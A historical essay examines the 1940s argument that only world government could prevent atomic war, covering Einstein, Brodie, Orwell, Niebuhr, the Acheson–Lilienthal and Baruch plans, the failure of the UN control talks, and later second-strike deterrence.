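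The catch is the word "constant". Suppose that the risk begins at 1% and falls by a twentieth of its value every year, because governments get better at managing crises or gradually stop being enemies. All the risks from now to the end of time then add up to about 20%, and the chance of *never* having a nuclear war is about 82%. So Einstein's certainty does not follow from the mere fact that there is some danger each year. It follows if the danger never drops below some fixed floor, however low. (A risk that sinks towards zero can also make war certain if it sinks slowly enough, for instance 1 in 100 this year, 1 in 101 next year, 1 in 102 the year after. But an argument for that would need to be very specific about how the risk changes.)

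Einstein and Reves argued that the risk of war would stay above some minimum as long as sovereign states existed, because state sovereignty caused war. Much of history supported them. Einstein thought war had been certain even before anyone built the atomic bomb. This was consistent with his argument, but it meant that all his evidence came from wars between countries that could not destroy each other in a day.

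The formula also gives no date. With an annual risk of 1%, the chance of war passes one half after 69 years, but war could come next year, and there is a 13% chance of no war in two centuries. Anyone who wanted a deadline had to assume a much higher annual risk. Szilard thought in 1947 that war was perhaps ten or fifteen years away and that the world had about one chance in ten of finding a way out. Read literally, those guesses together imply an annual risk of at least 14%. The general argument about sovereign states doesn't support a figure that high, which would have to come from a judgement about the United States and the Soviet Union in particular. Many people did expect war between the two countries soon.

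#### Viner and Brodie on retaliation

In September 1945, six weeks after Hiroshima, the University of Chicago held a conference on controlling atomic energy. It invited 46 people, including Jacob Viner, an economist at the university with no special knowledge of weapons. Viner wrote a memorandum for the meeting, which The New York Review of Books quotes in its text of a 1983 lecture on the temptation to use nuclear weapons. He expected the American monopoly to end and thought retaliation would then be unavoidable. "In this sense the atomic bomb is a war deterrent, a peace-making force," he wrote.

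Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would do the attacker more harm than the attack could do it good. Viner developed the idea that November in a talk at the same symposium where Oppenheimer spoke. The American Philosophical Society reprinted the talk, *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations*, in 2024. Viner noted that everyone agreed striking first would be an advantage. But according to Stanford University's slides on the paper, he expected countries to spread out their atomic forces, so an attacker could destroy the enemy's cities and still face its bombs.

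Brodie had studied under Viner and also attended the Chicago conference. He began his part of *The Absolute Weapon* by complaining that most people the public listened to treated war and obliteration as "completely synonymous" and therefore considered modern man obsolete (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2014). This is almost certainly a dig at Cousins. Brodie also disliked that advocates of world government argued on an "or else" basis, which kept anyone from asking whether their plan was feasible.

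Brodie objected mainly to Oppenheimer's remark that the bomb was "a weapon for aggressors", to which surprise and terror were as intrinsic as the material that exploded. Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation, an assumption Oppenheimer had not stated. A country that destroyed its enemy's cities and lost its own the next day would have gained very little from the surprise. It might win the war and still suffer far more than Germany had just suffered in losing one, and Brodie thought no victory was worth that.

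Brodie argued that retaliation did not have to be certain to deter an attack. A good chance of it, or even the attacker's belief in a good chance, would be enough, since the attacker had to decide beforehand. Brodie concluded that the chief purpose of the military establishment had until now been to win wars, and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

This reasoning starts from the scientists' own premises that the secret of the bomb would not last and that there was no defence against it. Each side would therefore be able to destroy the other, which made an attack unattractive. If the Soviet Union could not get the bomb, it could not retaliate against the United States, and if there were a good defence, a country could attack from behind it.

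Deterrence did not come free, and Brodie described what it would require. The bombs and the aircraft or rockets that carried them would have to be spread over many large reservations, underground where possible, with their own communications. The force could not take part in rescuing the cities. A fleet at sea would help, because an enemy cannot plot it on a map. And the commander would need authority to retaliate on his own once he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country, in case nobody was left to give the order. (This last item creates a danger of its own, since a commander can be certain and wrong.)

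The scientists could reply that nobody could retaliate without knowing who had planted hidden bombs. The Franck Report had imagined an enemy hiding bombs in American cities, and Condon had imagined one under the counter of a candy store. Brodie found the idea of such an attack "almost too preposterous to be worth answering". He argued that there were only two or three powers of the first rank, and that great powers did not attack each other without warning. Some expected an opening attack of 15,000 bombs, which would leave no one to retaliate. Brodie answered that no country could prepare so large an attack in secret.

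Brodie conceded other problems. A desperate or irresponsible ruler might not care about retaliation. Fear of war had been deeper in the 1930s than ever before and had not prevented one. Governments might use the horror of the bomb for blackmail, as Hitler had used the horror of bombing, and push their rivals through one crisis after another until war became unavoidable. And if a war started without atomic bombs, each side would fear that the other was about to use them. Brodie hoped that international control would succeed and wrote that he had no illusions about a purely military solution.

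In the formula's terms, Brodie argued that the threat of retaliation would lower *h*, perhaps a great deal. He did not argue that it would bring the risk to zero or keep it falling, so someone could accept his whole essay and still believe that war would eventually come.

Few of the scientists favored deterrence. In its 2007 introduction to *One World or None*, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that this was because they wrongly expected a world of several wary nuclear powers with shifting alliances, like Europe before 1914, where it would be harder to know whom to threaten. They also feared that generals would treat atomic bombs as larger ordinary bombs. By 1947 Einstein had come to accept a stockpile for deterrence as a stopgap, but he wanted the United States to promise never to use it first.

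#### Orwell's "peace that is no peace"

Orwell thought the likeliest outcome was that two or three "monstrous super-states" would have the bomb and tacitly agree never to use it against one another. They would use it, or threaten to, only against people who could not retaliate. He came to this view by the end of his essay, although it opens by saying that everyone is quite likely to be blown to pieces within five years.

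Orwell argued that ordinary people can fight their governments, and small countries can fight large ones, when the best weapon is cheap and simple, like a musket, but that power collects in a few hands when it is expensive, like a tank or a battleship. The atomic bomb was the most expensive weapon yet. He thought it would leave subject peoples with no hope of revolt and its owners with no hope of conquering each other. Large-scale wars would probably end, but they would give way to "a peace that is no peace". The result might be an epoch "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity", in a permanent state of what he called "cold war".

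Orwell's argument is in some ways a stronger answer than Brodie's to the claim that survival requires world government, because it describes a world that survives indefinitely with no authority above its states. Orwell hated that prospect, so he was not engaging in wishful thinking. But the stability he described depended on the bomb being expensive and hard to make. He said that if it had been as easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have plunged the world back into barbarism. The only reason he gave for a tacit agreement to hold through every crisis was that neither side could win.

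### Premise 5: only an authority with a monopoly of force can stop them

Reves believed it was a law of history that wars happen wherever separate social units of equal sovereignty come into contact, and that they "cease the moment sovereign power is transferred" to a larger unit. By his reasoning, nations would stop fighting each other under a world government, as cities had when they came under nations. Finletter (1948), in *World Government*, extended the argument to survival, telling students at Dartmouth College that a world union was the only check on a total war that would destroy society.

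The American Civil War is an obvious exception to Reves's law. The states had transferred their sovereign power to a federal government by 1789, but in 1861 they began a war that killed more than 600,000 people.

Richard Fagley, a Protestant writer on international affairs, set out the objections most fully at the time in *World Government vs. World Community* (Fagley, 1946). He was not hostile to the aim, which the American churches had already adopted as a long-term goal. He objected to the idea that government alone would end war, as if it were enough to exorcise "the particular devil of national sovereignty". He argued that constitutions come out of bargains between conflicting interests, and that without such bargains there would have been no American federation. Drafting a perfect world constitution would not avoid that conflict. Dunn had noticed the same habit of mind in the physicists,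 who he thought expected mechanical answers because they were used to them in their own field.

#### Niebuhr: community comes before government

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, the best-known critic of this kind, made his fullest argument in "The Illusion of World Government", which Foreign Affairs published in April 1949. He argued that people cannot create a government simply by deciding to have one, and that a government has only limited power to turn its subjects into a community. A police force can deal with a few criminals because nearly everyone else accepts the law. If half the population rejects it, the police become one side in a civil war. A world state would therefore need a world community with shared loyalties and some shared idea of justice, and Americans and Russians had little of either in common.

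Niebuhr had been saying this for years. *Factors of Cohesion*, a wartime essay in The Spectator that is probably his, says that the world community "must grow" and that nobody can manufacture it. Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal* reports that Niebuhr wrote in March 1946 that all human communities had "a long history of organic cohesion" before they began consciously to reshape themselves. In Niebuhr's view, it was a myth that people had once founded states by signing a contract, and Americans were especially prone to believe it because their own founding looked like such a contract.

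Advocates of world government replied that the bomb itself would supply the cohesion that critics said the world lacked. They reasoned that a common danger makes people cooperate, and that the bomb was the greatest common danger there had ever been. Cousins called it an "atomic solvent" that could dissolve national sovereignty. Einstein wrote that it might "intimidate the human race into bringing order into its international affairs".

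Fagley thought advocates of world government had misdescribed people's fear. In his view, Americans feared Russians with atomic bombs, and Russians feared Americans with them, rather than atomic war in the abstract. He argued that this mutual fear drives people apart. The thirteen American states had united partly because they all feared the same foreigners, and he quoted John Jay's arguments in the Federalist Papers about the dangers from Britain, France and Spain. But the world as a whole has no foreigners to fear. Niebuhr made the same point in 1949, arguing that many peoples had united against a common enemy but none had united because they feared each other.

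At first sight, the objection that a world government was out of reach does little to weaken the claim that it was necessary, since it could be both. Niebuhr also did not think the world was safe without one. Sabella's *The Peril and Promise of World Community* describes Niebuhr's view of the century as a stark choice between taking the risk of building a world community and remaining trapped in repeated global wars.

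If community keeps the peace inside countries, and the police deal only with the exceptions, then the monopoly of force is not the main cause of that peace. Niebuhr's readers did not always draw the further conclusion that two countries with enough in common might stay at peace without any government above them. Britain and the United States had stayed at peace since 1815, through several angry disputes and with navies that could have fought. If so, world government is not necessary for peace, even in the long run. This doesn't solve the problem of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1949, which had very little in common, but it counts against Reves's law.

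#### The fear of world tyranny

The fear that a universal state would be a tyranny is much older than the bomb, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces it to Kant. The worry became more immediate in the 1940s because people had a likely tyrant in mind. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, whom Fagley quotes, said that the Soviets "would not agree to a world state unless they ruled it", and that Americans wouldn't either.

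Einstein replied that a world government, though to some extent evil like any government, was less evil than another war. He also argued that refusing world government would not avoid the danger of tyranny, because the coming wars would end with one power supreme over everyone else. On this view, people could only choose between a world government with safeguards and a world empire without them. This argument is effective if one already believes that war is certain. To someone who found Brodie persuasive, it meant accepting a real tyranny to prevent a war that might never happen.

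In 1947 Einstein admitted that he was unsure whether the world authority could be confined to security, as he hoped. As a further safeguard, he wanted to mix soldiers from different countries and station them away from home, as the Austro-Hungarian Empire had done with its regiments, so that local loyalties would influence them less. The precedent was questionable, because the empire had broken up along national lines in 1918.

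Fagley extended the tyranny objection, writing that even if governments did establish a world state, its tyranny or weakness might lead to a worldwide civil war as terrible as any war between nations. William Fox, another member of the Yale group, had warned against creating a world monopoly of force before there was a world community of values for it to serve.

This objection applies the "sooner or later" argument to world government itself. Einstein admitted that a state that no member could leave ran some risk of civil war. If that risk stayed at 0.5% a year, the chance of avoiding a world civil war for 500 years would be about 8%. A civil war in a disarmed world might begin without atomic bombs, but both sides would know how to make them. So advocates of world government had to show that its annual risk would be lower than that of separate states, or that it would fall over time, and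 a critic could hope that the risk from separate states would also fall.

### The Soviet scientists' letter

In November 1947, the Moscow magazine New Times published a reply to Einstein's October open letter to the United Nations. Four of the best-known scientists in the Soviet Union signed it: the physicists Sergei Vavilov and Abram Ioffe, the chemist Nikolai Semyonov and the electrochemist Alexander Frumkin. They wrote respectfully about Einstein but said his good intentions were serving the enemies of peace.

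Einstein's Soviet critics argued that, in the world as it stood, a world government would be a cover for the supremacy of American capital. Foreign armies had invaded the Soviet Union after the 1917 revolution and again in 1941, and the critics believed it had survived because it was independent. Einstein was asking it to give up that independence to a body in which capitalist countries would outnumber it, and they did not believe that popular elections would change this. They also objected to his willingness to start without the Soviet Union, which looked to them like a plan for an alliance against it.

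Einstein replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 1948. He understood why Russians distrusted the West and agreed with his colleagues about many of capitalism's faults, but he thought they blamed it for every evil in the world. He found it inconsistent that they passionately opposed anarchy in economic life but defended it just as passionately between nations, in the form of unlimited sovereignty. Such sovereignty let each country pursue its aims by war, so every country had to prepare for war constantly. Einstein wanted world government because he saw no other way to remove this danger, and he believed that avoiding total destruction had to come before every other aim.

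The four signatories could not have published anything that contradicted Soviet policy in 1947, so the letter is good evidence of what their government would accept but poor evidence of what they privately believed. Their main objection, the Soviet counterpart of Vandenberg's, had some merit. Whoever held the majority would control a world government, and the Soviet Union could count on very few votes at the time.

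Einstein had anticipated most of this criticism. In his second Atlantic article, published the same month as the letter, he wrote that Soviet leaders believed they could not preserve their social structure under a supranational regime and would do everything to prevent one. He hoped they would adapt once it existed, because he had heard that Russians resisted what they did not want and then accommodated themselves to it. In his 1948 reply, he argued that survival took priority. But this could persuade only people who already agreed that separate states could not survive, which was the point in dispute.

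### Einstein's case against small steps

Many critics proposed a gradual approach instead. Philip Marshall Brown argued in the *American Journal of International Law* that nobody could "replace" international law without chaos, and that the United Nations should improve and strengthen it until something like world law evolved. Viner doubted that a world government could arise while two states dominated, because it would require power to be spread more evenly. According to Stanford University's summary, he put his hopes in diplomacy between the great powers and in the United Nations' economic and social work, which might slowly foster a sense of community.

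Einstein argued that gradualism was dangerous in itself. While the United States took small steps, it would be keeping the secret of the bomb without having given other countries a convincing reason. They would assume the worst, and fear and suspicion would grow faster than the new institutions. People who thought they were approaching peace one step at a time would be "contributing by their slow pace to the coming of war". The American monopoly would not last long, and after that it would be too late for a generous offer. He therefore wanted the United States to announce at once that it would hand the secret to a world government.

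The argument is stronger than it may look, and relations between the two countries did deteriorate much as he said. But Fagley observed in April 1946 that the campaign for world government was having the same effect. The Soviet press was attacking "reactionaries" who used the bomb as a threat to force changes in the United Nations Charter, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had told the new organisation in London that such talk was dangerous. Fagley argued that a thousand orators on American street corners would not persuade the Russians, and that a frontal attack on the great powers' veto might wreck the United Nations, the only existing machinery for cooperation. He gave Einstein credit for at least wanting to let the Russians draft the constitution first. He was much harder on the idea of starting with a union of democracies, and thought no proposal was more likely to make the situation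 explode. Much the same objection applied to Einstein's 1947 plan to go ahead without the Soviet Union if it refused to join.

The underlying disagreement between the two sides was about the annual risk of war. Twenty years of patient community-building would carry an 18% chance of catastrophe if the risk is 1% a year, and a 64% chance if it is 5%. The lower chance may be worth accepting for an institution that will hold together, but at the higher one almost any gamble on speed looks better. Einstein would not name a date for the war, but his argument for haste makes sense only if he thought it was fairly close.

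### Which premise was weakest in 1946?

By the end of 1946, a reader of these arguments could have accepted the premises about secrecy and defence with some confidence. Critics of those premises mostly relied on the cost of the bomb or the record of older weapons, and Einstein and Brodie had answered both points. The prediction of an arms race was reasonable, but the claim that war would come "sooner or later" was unproven. History supported it, but no two countries had yet been able to destroy each other's cities, so nobody could know whether wars would remain as frequent as before or whether there was a minimum below which the risk could not fall.

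The weakest premise was that *only* an authority with a monopoly of force could stop armed states from fighting. If "stop" means making war impossible forever, retaliation couldn't do it, as Brodie admitted, and neither could inspection. But a world government couldn't do it either, since even Einstein allowed that it might end in civil war. If "stop" means making war unlikely for a long time, a world government might do it, but so might fear of retaliation, an inspection system, a gradual growth of common interests, or several of these at once. In both senses, the claim that only a world government could do it is false, or at least unsupported. Advocates of world government tended to reject alternatives for not making war impossible, while accepting their own proposal if it would make war unlikely.

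This did not require hindsight, since Viner wrote down the main rival explanation of how peace might last in September 1945, and Brodie's book was in print the following year. But nobody could tell in 1946 how well the alternatives would work, and a cautious person could have accepted Brodie's logic and still thought the chance of a nuclear war before the end of the century was uncomfortably high.

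## Why was neither world government nor international control achieved?

No major power proposed a plan for world government to the others. Governments did negotiate from June 1946 to November 1949 over international control, which would have required much less of them. The reasons those talks failed also explain most of why world government was not achieved, since a state unwilling to hand over its uranium plants was very unlikely to hand over its army.

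The talks on international control took place in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study written for the US Congress, reports that the General Assembly created the Commission in January 1946 without a dissenting vote. At the Soviet Union's request, the Commission answered on security matters to the Security Council, where each of the five great powers had a veto.

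### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

Secretary of State James Byrnes needed an American position before the Commission met, so he set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee passed the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority. Three more were industrial executives, and the fifth was Oppenheimer, who taught the others the physics.

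The consultants Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began with the common idea that governments would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. After seven weeks, they unanimously rejected it in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. A plant that makes reactor fuel does nearly everything a bomb-material plant does, so an inspector would have to judge what its owners meant to do with the product. One uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Few able people would want the job, which the consultants thought offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research of their own would also soon fall behind the science and might not recognise a new kind of factory.

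The consultants worried about rivalry more than any of this. Like Dunn, they expected countries to cheat out of mutual suspicion as long as each could lawfully run dangerous plants.

They therefore proposed transferring the dangerous work from nations to an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, which reactors can also turn into bomb material. It would run the mines, the refineries, the plants that enriched uranium and the reactors that made plutonium. It would also do all the research on atomic explosives, so that nobody could know more about bombs than it did. Countries and companies could have the rest, including medical isotopes, small research reactors and power stations burning fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants guessed that about half of any future atomic power industry would be an international monopoly.

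Once the Authority owned all the uranium, a mine run by anyone else would be a violation whatever its purpose, and the consultants called merely opening one a "red light". The same applied to a separation plant or a plutonium reactor. A government that wanted bombs would have to hide a whole chain of mines, factories and laboratories for years, and the discovery of any one of them would expose the program.

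The Authority would have had at most a token guard, too little to stop a government it caught breaking the agreement, so the consultants proposed spreading its plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one government seized the ones on its soil, the others could seize theirs and start arming from roughly the same point. Like Brodie's deterrence, the plan still relied on governments' fear of how other states would respond, but it gave those states time to respond and would have made a surprise atomic attack very difficult.

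The report's weakest technical point was "denaturing", mixing bomb material with another form of the same element so that it would work in a reactor but not explode. The consultants admitted that a skilled country could undo this. Other scientists, and Groves, attacked the idea soon after the report came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge the hope misguided. Uranium also proved far more common than people had thought. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, writes that by the 1950s controlling every mine was no longer workable, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers.

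### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

Two days after the consultants finished, Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American case. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, and had altered it by the time he addressed the Commission on 14 June 1946.

Bernard Baruch changed the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to return much of the mining and refining to private industry. More importantly, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any government that broke the agreement, and he wanted to bar the great powers from using their vetoes to escape it. The UN Charter gave the Soviet Union a veto, and the Soviets expected to lose almost any vote without it.

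Acheson and Walter Lippmann thought Baruch's insistence on removing the veto was pointless. If inspectors caught a great power building bombs, the others would either go to war with it or not, and a UN vote would hardly settle the matter. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was vital, which made it difficult for him to give way.

The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch wanted the control system running before the United States stopped making bombs and destroyed those it had. The first step would be a survey of uranium deposits, including those in the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could see the results and then withdraw. They list this veto among Baruch's changes to the consultants' plan, but the consultants had also put control of raw materials first and had not said when American bomb production should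 end. However, they had left most of the timetable to negotiation, while Baruch made fixed demands.

Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union on 19 June. Under his three-page treaty, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), signatories would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months. According to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, they would also have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violators. Committees would later work out how to verify compliance, and the veto would stay.

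Another press report, *Soviet's Proposal*, explained that each country would punish violators within its own borders. A government that secretly built bombs would therefore have had to prosecute itself. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells.

Each government had chosen the order of steps that left it safer if the other cheated. If governments had adopted Baruch's plan and it had broken down after a year, the United States would still have had its bombs, along with a map of Soviet uranium deposits. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have had no bombs, although it would have kept its plants and the people who knew how to use them, and nobody would have inspected the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, recognized this at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two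 cards", its secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue.

The arsenal in dispute held only about seven bombs at the end of 1946. Hardly anyone knew this, and American officers had drawn up a war plan that January that called for 196. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were.

### The vote of December 1946

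In July, Gromyko told the Commission's main committee that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The delegates then asked a committee of scientists a narrower question, whether control was technically possible. The scientists reported in October that they had found no reason to think it was impossible. Their Soviet colleague called the conclusion hypothetical because it relied on information, most of it American, that he considered incomplete.

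Later that month the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked both the plan and Baruch personally in the General Assembly. But during the same session he conceded that no veto should apply to the control agency's day-to-day decisions.

On 5 December Baruch asked the Commission to adopt his principles in a report to the Security Council by the end of the year. Gromyko sent the text to Moscow on 16 December (Gromyko 1946, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*). The next day he stopped taking part in the debate, saying that he needed more time to study the text.

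The Soviet Union did not veto the Baruch Plan in 1946. In the final vote, on 30 December, it abstained along with Poland, and the other ten countries voted in favour, as Kihss (1946) reported for the New York Herald Tribune in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Kihss and Wu place the vote in the Atomic Energy Commission, while Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council. It must have been the Commission, because twelve countries took part and the Security Council had only eleven members at the time. The twelfth was Canada, which had a seat on the Commission.

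Kihss was much too hopeful when he called the vote a triumph for the American plan and thought the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. In the same meeting Gromyko had asked to go through the American proposals item by item, and he still wanted a treaty banning the bomb without delay.

Baruch and his staff then resigned. The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent it back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission adopted a second report that September, again with ten votes, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it. In May 1948 the Commission declared an impasse. The Soviet Union finally used its veto that summer, when the Security Council considered all three of the Commission's reports. In the autumn the General Assembly approved the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the resolution was not binding. The talks ended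 in November 1949, less than three months after the first Soviet test.

### Why the talks failed

The simplest explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb and no terms would have changed his mind. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians consider him unlikely to have accepted any form of international control. He was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and he did not want foreign inspectors in his country. On 25 December 1946, five days before the vote in New York, Soviet physicists in Moscow started up their first reactor. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but the evidence they have supports this explanation.

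Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, which was probably also true. The United States had discharged nearly seven million men from its army by April 1946 and was starting to rely on the bomb instead of troops to counter the Soviet army in Europe. If Groves was right that a Soviet bomb was some twenty years away, the United States could stay far ahead without an agreement.

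The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, held that even a 99 per cent guarantee was not enough, a standard no inspection system could have met. Their position follows from Dunn's point that a few hidden bombs become more valuable as other countries disarm.

Espionage probably mattered less. In February 1946 American newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. The news frightened the public and strengthened those who wanted the army to run the domestic atomic energy programme. But the Acheson–Lilienthal Report still came out the next month, and historians disagree about how far the spying changed American policy towards the Soviet Union. Spying may also have made the American offer less attractive to Moscow. The United States was offering scientific information as an early reward for cooperation, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist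 at Los Alamos, had already given the Soviet Union a good deal of it.

The most serious obstacle was inspection, and more generous negotiators would not have removed it. Inspectors who saw enough to reassure Washington would also have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were, which American bombers could have used to target them. Inspection would also have opened up a closed dictatorship. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have told the Americans enough without seeming to Soviet leaders to threaten their existence.

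They conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes and removing one would not have prevented it. Better-informed officials or a more tactful negotiator than Baruch would probably have failed too. They also think that any agreement the two countries reached might soon have collapsed.

Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but he also blamed his own government for working through United Nations committees instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course". His argument implies that a deal was possible, but only under a different Soviet leader. Zaidi and Dafoe accept this as one of several remote possibilities. Others include a Soviet Union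 content to be the junior power, and two countries of equal strength, which could have made equal concessions.

The United States might also have tried to keep its monopoly by force, as Russell had suggested in 1945. A few years later he was urging the US government to threaten war, and several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later. Its planners did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were, and they expected the Soviet army to respond by overrunning much of Europe. The public was also tired of war.

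### The rise and fall of the world federalists

Outside the negotiations, the idea of world government was popular. In August 1946, Gallup asked Americans whether the United Nations should become a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations, including those of the United States. 54 per cent said yes and 24 per cent said no.

This support was probably shallow. According to polls from September 1945 that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. The following month, only 17 per cent wanted the Security Council to control the bomb, but 67 per cent wanted the leading countries to agree never to use it. Many people evidently liked the idea of a world authority but not the specific concessions it would require.

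In February 1947 several small groups merged in Asheville, North Carolina, to form the United World Federalists. Their first president was Cord Meyer, a 26-year-old former marine. By 1949 the organisation had about 47,000 members in some 720 chapters. More than twenty state legislatures had passed resolutions supporting world federation, and a few wanted a convention to amend the US Constitution so that the country could join such a federation.

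That June, members of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution that would have made it a "fundamental objective" of American foreign policy to develop the United Nations into a world federation. It eventually had 111 sponsors, about a quarter of the House, including the future presidents John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford.

The movement grew while the talks on international control were failing. Every Soviet refusal made it easier to argue that sovereign states would never control the bomb by agreement, but also harder to explain why the Soviet Union would ever join a federation. The federalists had no good answer to that problem. The House held hearings on the resolution in October 1949, a few weeks after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test. The State Department advised against the resolution, and it never came to a vote.

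The Cold War had already made this kind of campaigning risky. In March 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called Edward Condon, a contributor to *One World or None*, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Zaidi and Dafoe report that the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin. In 1950 the FBI opened an investigation of Einstein that eventually filled more than 1,500 pages. Even officials who trusted the scientists' loyalty often considered them childish. The diplomat George Kennan, who met some of them in 1946, found them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".

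The Korean War did the most damage to the movement for world government. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council and could not use its veto, so the United Nations authorised an American-led force to fight a Soviet ally. Americans who had imagined the United Nations growing into a world government now saw it as one side in a war. Veterans' groups accused the federalists of disloyalty, and several American states withdrew their resolutions supporting world government. In 1952 Congress barred American contributions to any international organisation that promoted "one world government".

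Some leading federalists had left for government jobs by then. Finletter, who had told Dartmouth students that only a world union could prevent total war, became Secretary of the Air Force in April 1950. Meyer joined the Central Intelligence Agency in 1951.

### Distrust as the reason and the obstacle

Countries that trust each other have little need of international control. The less they trust each other, the more thorough the control has to be, and the less willing they are to accept it. Hardly anyone in Washington wanted an international authority to protect the United States from a British bomb, although British scientists had helped to build the American one. Gromyko's three-page proposal might have been enough for two friendly governments, but the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other. Baruch's plan was designed to work despite that distrust, which also kept them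 from agreeing on it.

Most of the causes of the failure were not independent, because they had the same source. Stalin's dislike of inspectors, the Joint Chiefs' standard of proof and the quarrel over who should disarm first were all forms of distrust. If the distrust had faded, most of the obstacles would have faded too, but so would much of the need for an Atomic Development Authority. World government had the same problem on a larger scale. Einstein hoped that a common government would in time create trust, while Niebuhr thought that trust had to come first, and neither could say how to begin with the Soviet Union of 1946.

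The negotiations made things worse. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of that year the American administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviet government also valued the talks as propaganda. Each side could then treat the other's refusals as evidence of bad intentions. Three days before the December vote, Baruch declared that only would-be violators wanted a veto, although the United States had insisted on having one when it helped found the United Nations the year before.

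## What prevented nuclear war instead?

By the end of 1950 the United States and the Soviet Union both had atomic bombs, had given up on controlling them by agreement, and were backing opposite sides in Korea. Many of the scientists had expected such conditions to lead to atomic war, but they did not. Either something other than a world government prevented it, or the danger was smaller than it looked, or the world was lucky. Historians and political scientists have proposed many substitutes for world government. Their effects are hard to separate because most of them operated at the same time and there is only one history to test them on.

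### Forces that can survive a surprise attack

Brodie had forecast in 1946 that fear of retaliation could keep the peace, but for more than a decade neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure of retaliating. American bombers stood in the open on a limited number of airfields. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, pointed out in Foreign Affairs in January 1959 that any bomber surviving a Soviet attack would still have to receive its orders, reach the Soviet Union on the fuel it had, get through the air defences and destroy its target. Soviet bombers were fewer and probably easier to destroy on the ground.

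Both countries then built a second-strike capability, nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. The American submarine George Washington began its first patrol with 16 nuclear missiles in November 1960, and soon afterwards the United States started putting other missiles into concrete silos. The Soviet Union had a similar mix of submarine and silo missiles by about 1970.

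Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles in silos and 160 more on submarines that nobody can find. An attacker fires two warheads at every silo, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target. Each silo has a 4% chance of surviving both (0.2 × 0.2), so after the attacker has used 2,000 warheads, about 40 missiles remain in silos and all 160 remain at sea. Those 200 missiles could destroy every large city in the attacker's country. Even if the defending country had no submarines, the attacker would need five warheads per silo for a better than even chance of destroying all 1,000 missiles.

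Forces like these also make a crisis less dangerous. Take a government that fears an attack and cares only about limiting its own losses. Let *W* be the damage if it waits and the enemy strikes first, *F* the damage from retaliation if it strikes first itself, and *q* the chance that the enemy really is about to attack. Waiting costs *qW* on average and striking costs *F*, so striking first makes sense only if

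*q* > *F* / *W*

If a first strike would cut the damage to a tenth, a government has reason to strike once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 10%. The enemy can reason the same way, so each side's fear of attack makes it more dangerous to the other. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. But if a first strike would barely reduce the damage, *F*/*W* is close to 1, and a government would gain from striking first only if it were almost certain of being attacked.

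Second-strike forces weakened the premise that only an authority with a monopoly of force could stop armed states from fighting. But they depended on the premise that there was no defence against the bomb. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to two missile-defence sites each, so that both would remain open to retaliation. The treaty thus preserved the lack of a defence, which the scientists of 1946 had seen as a large part of the danger.

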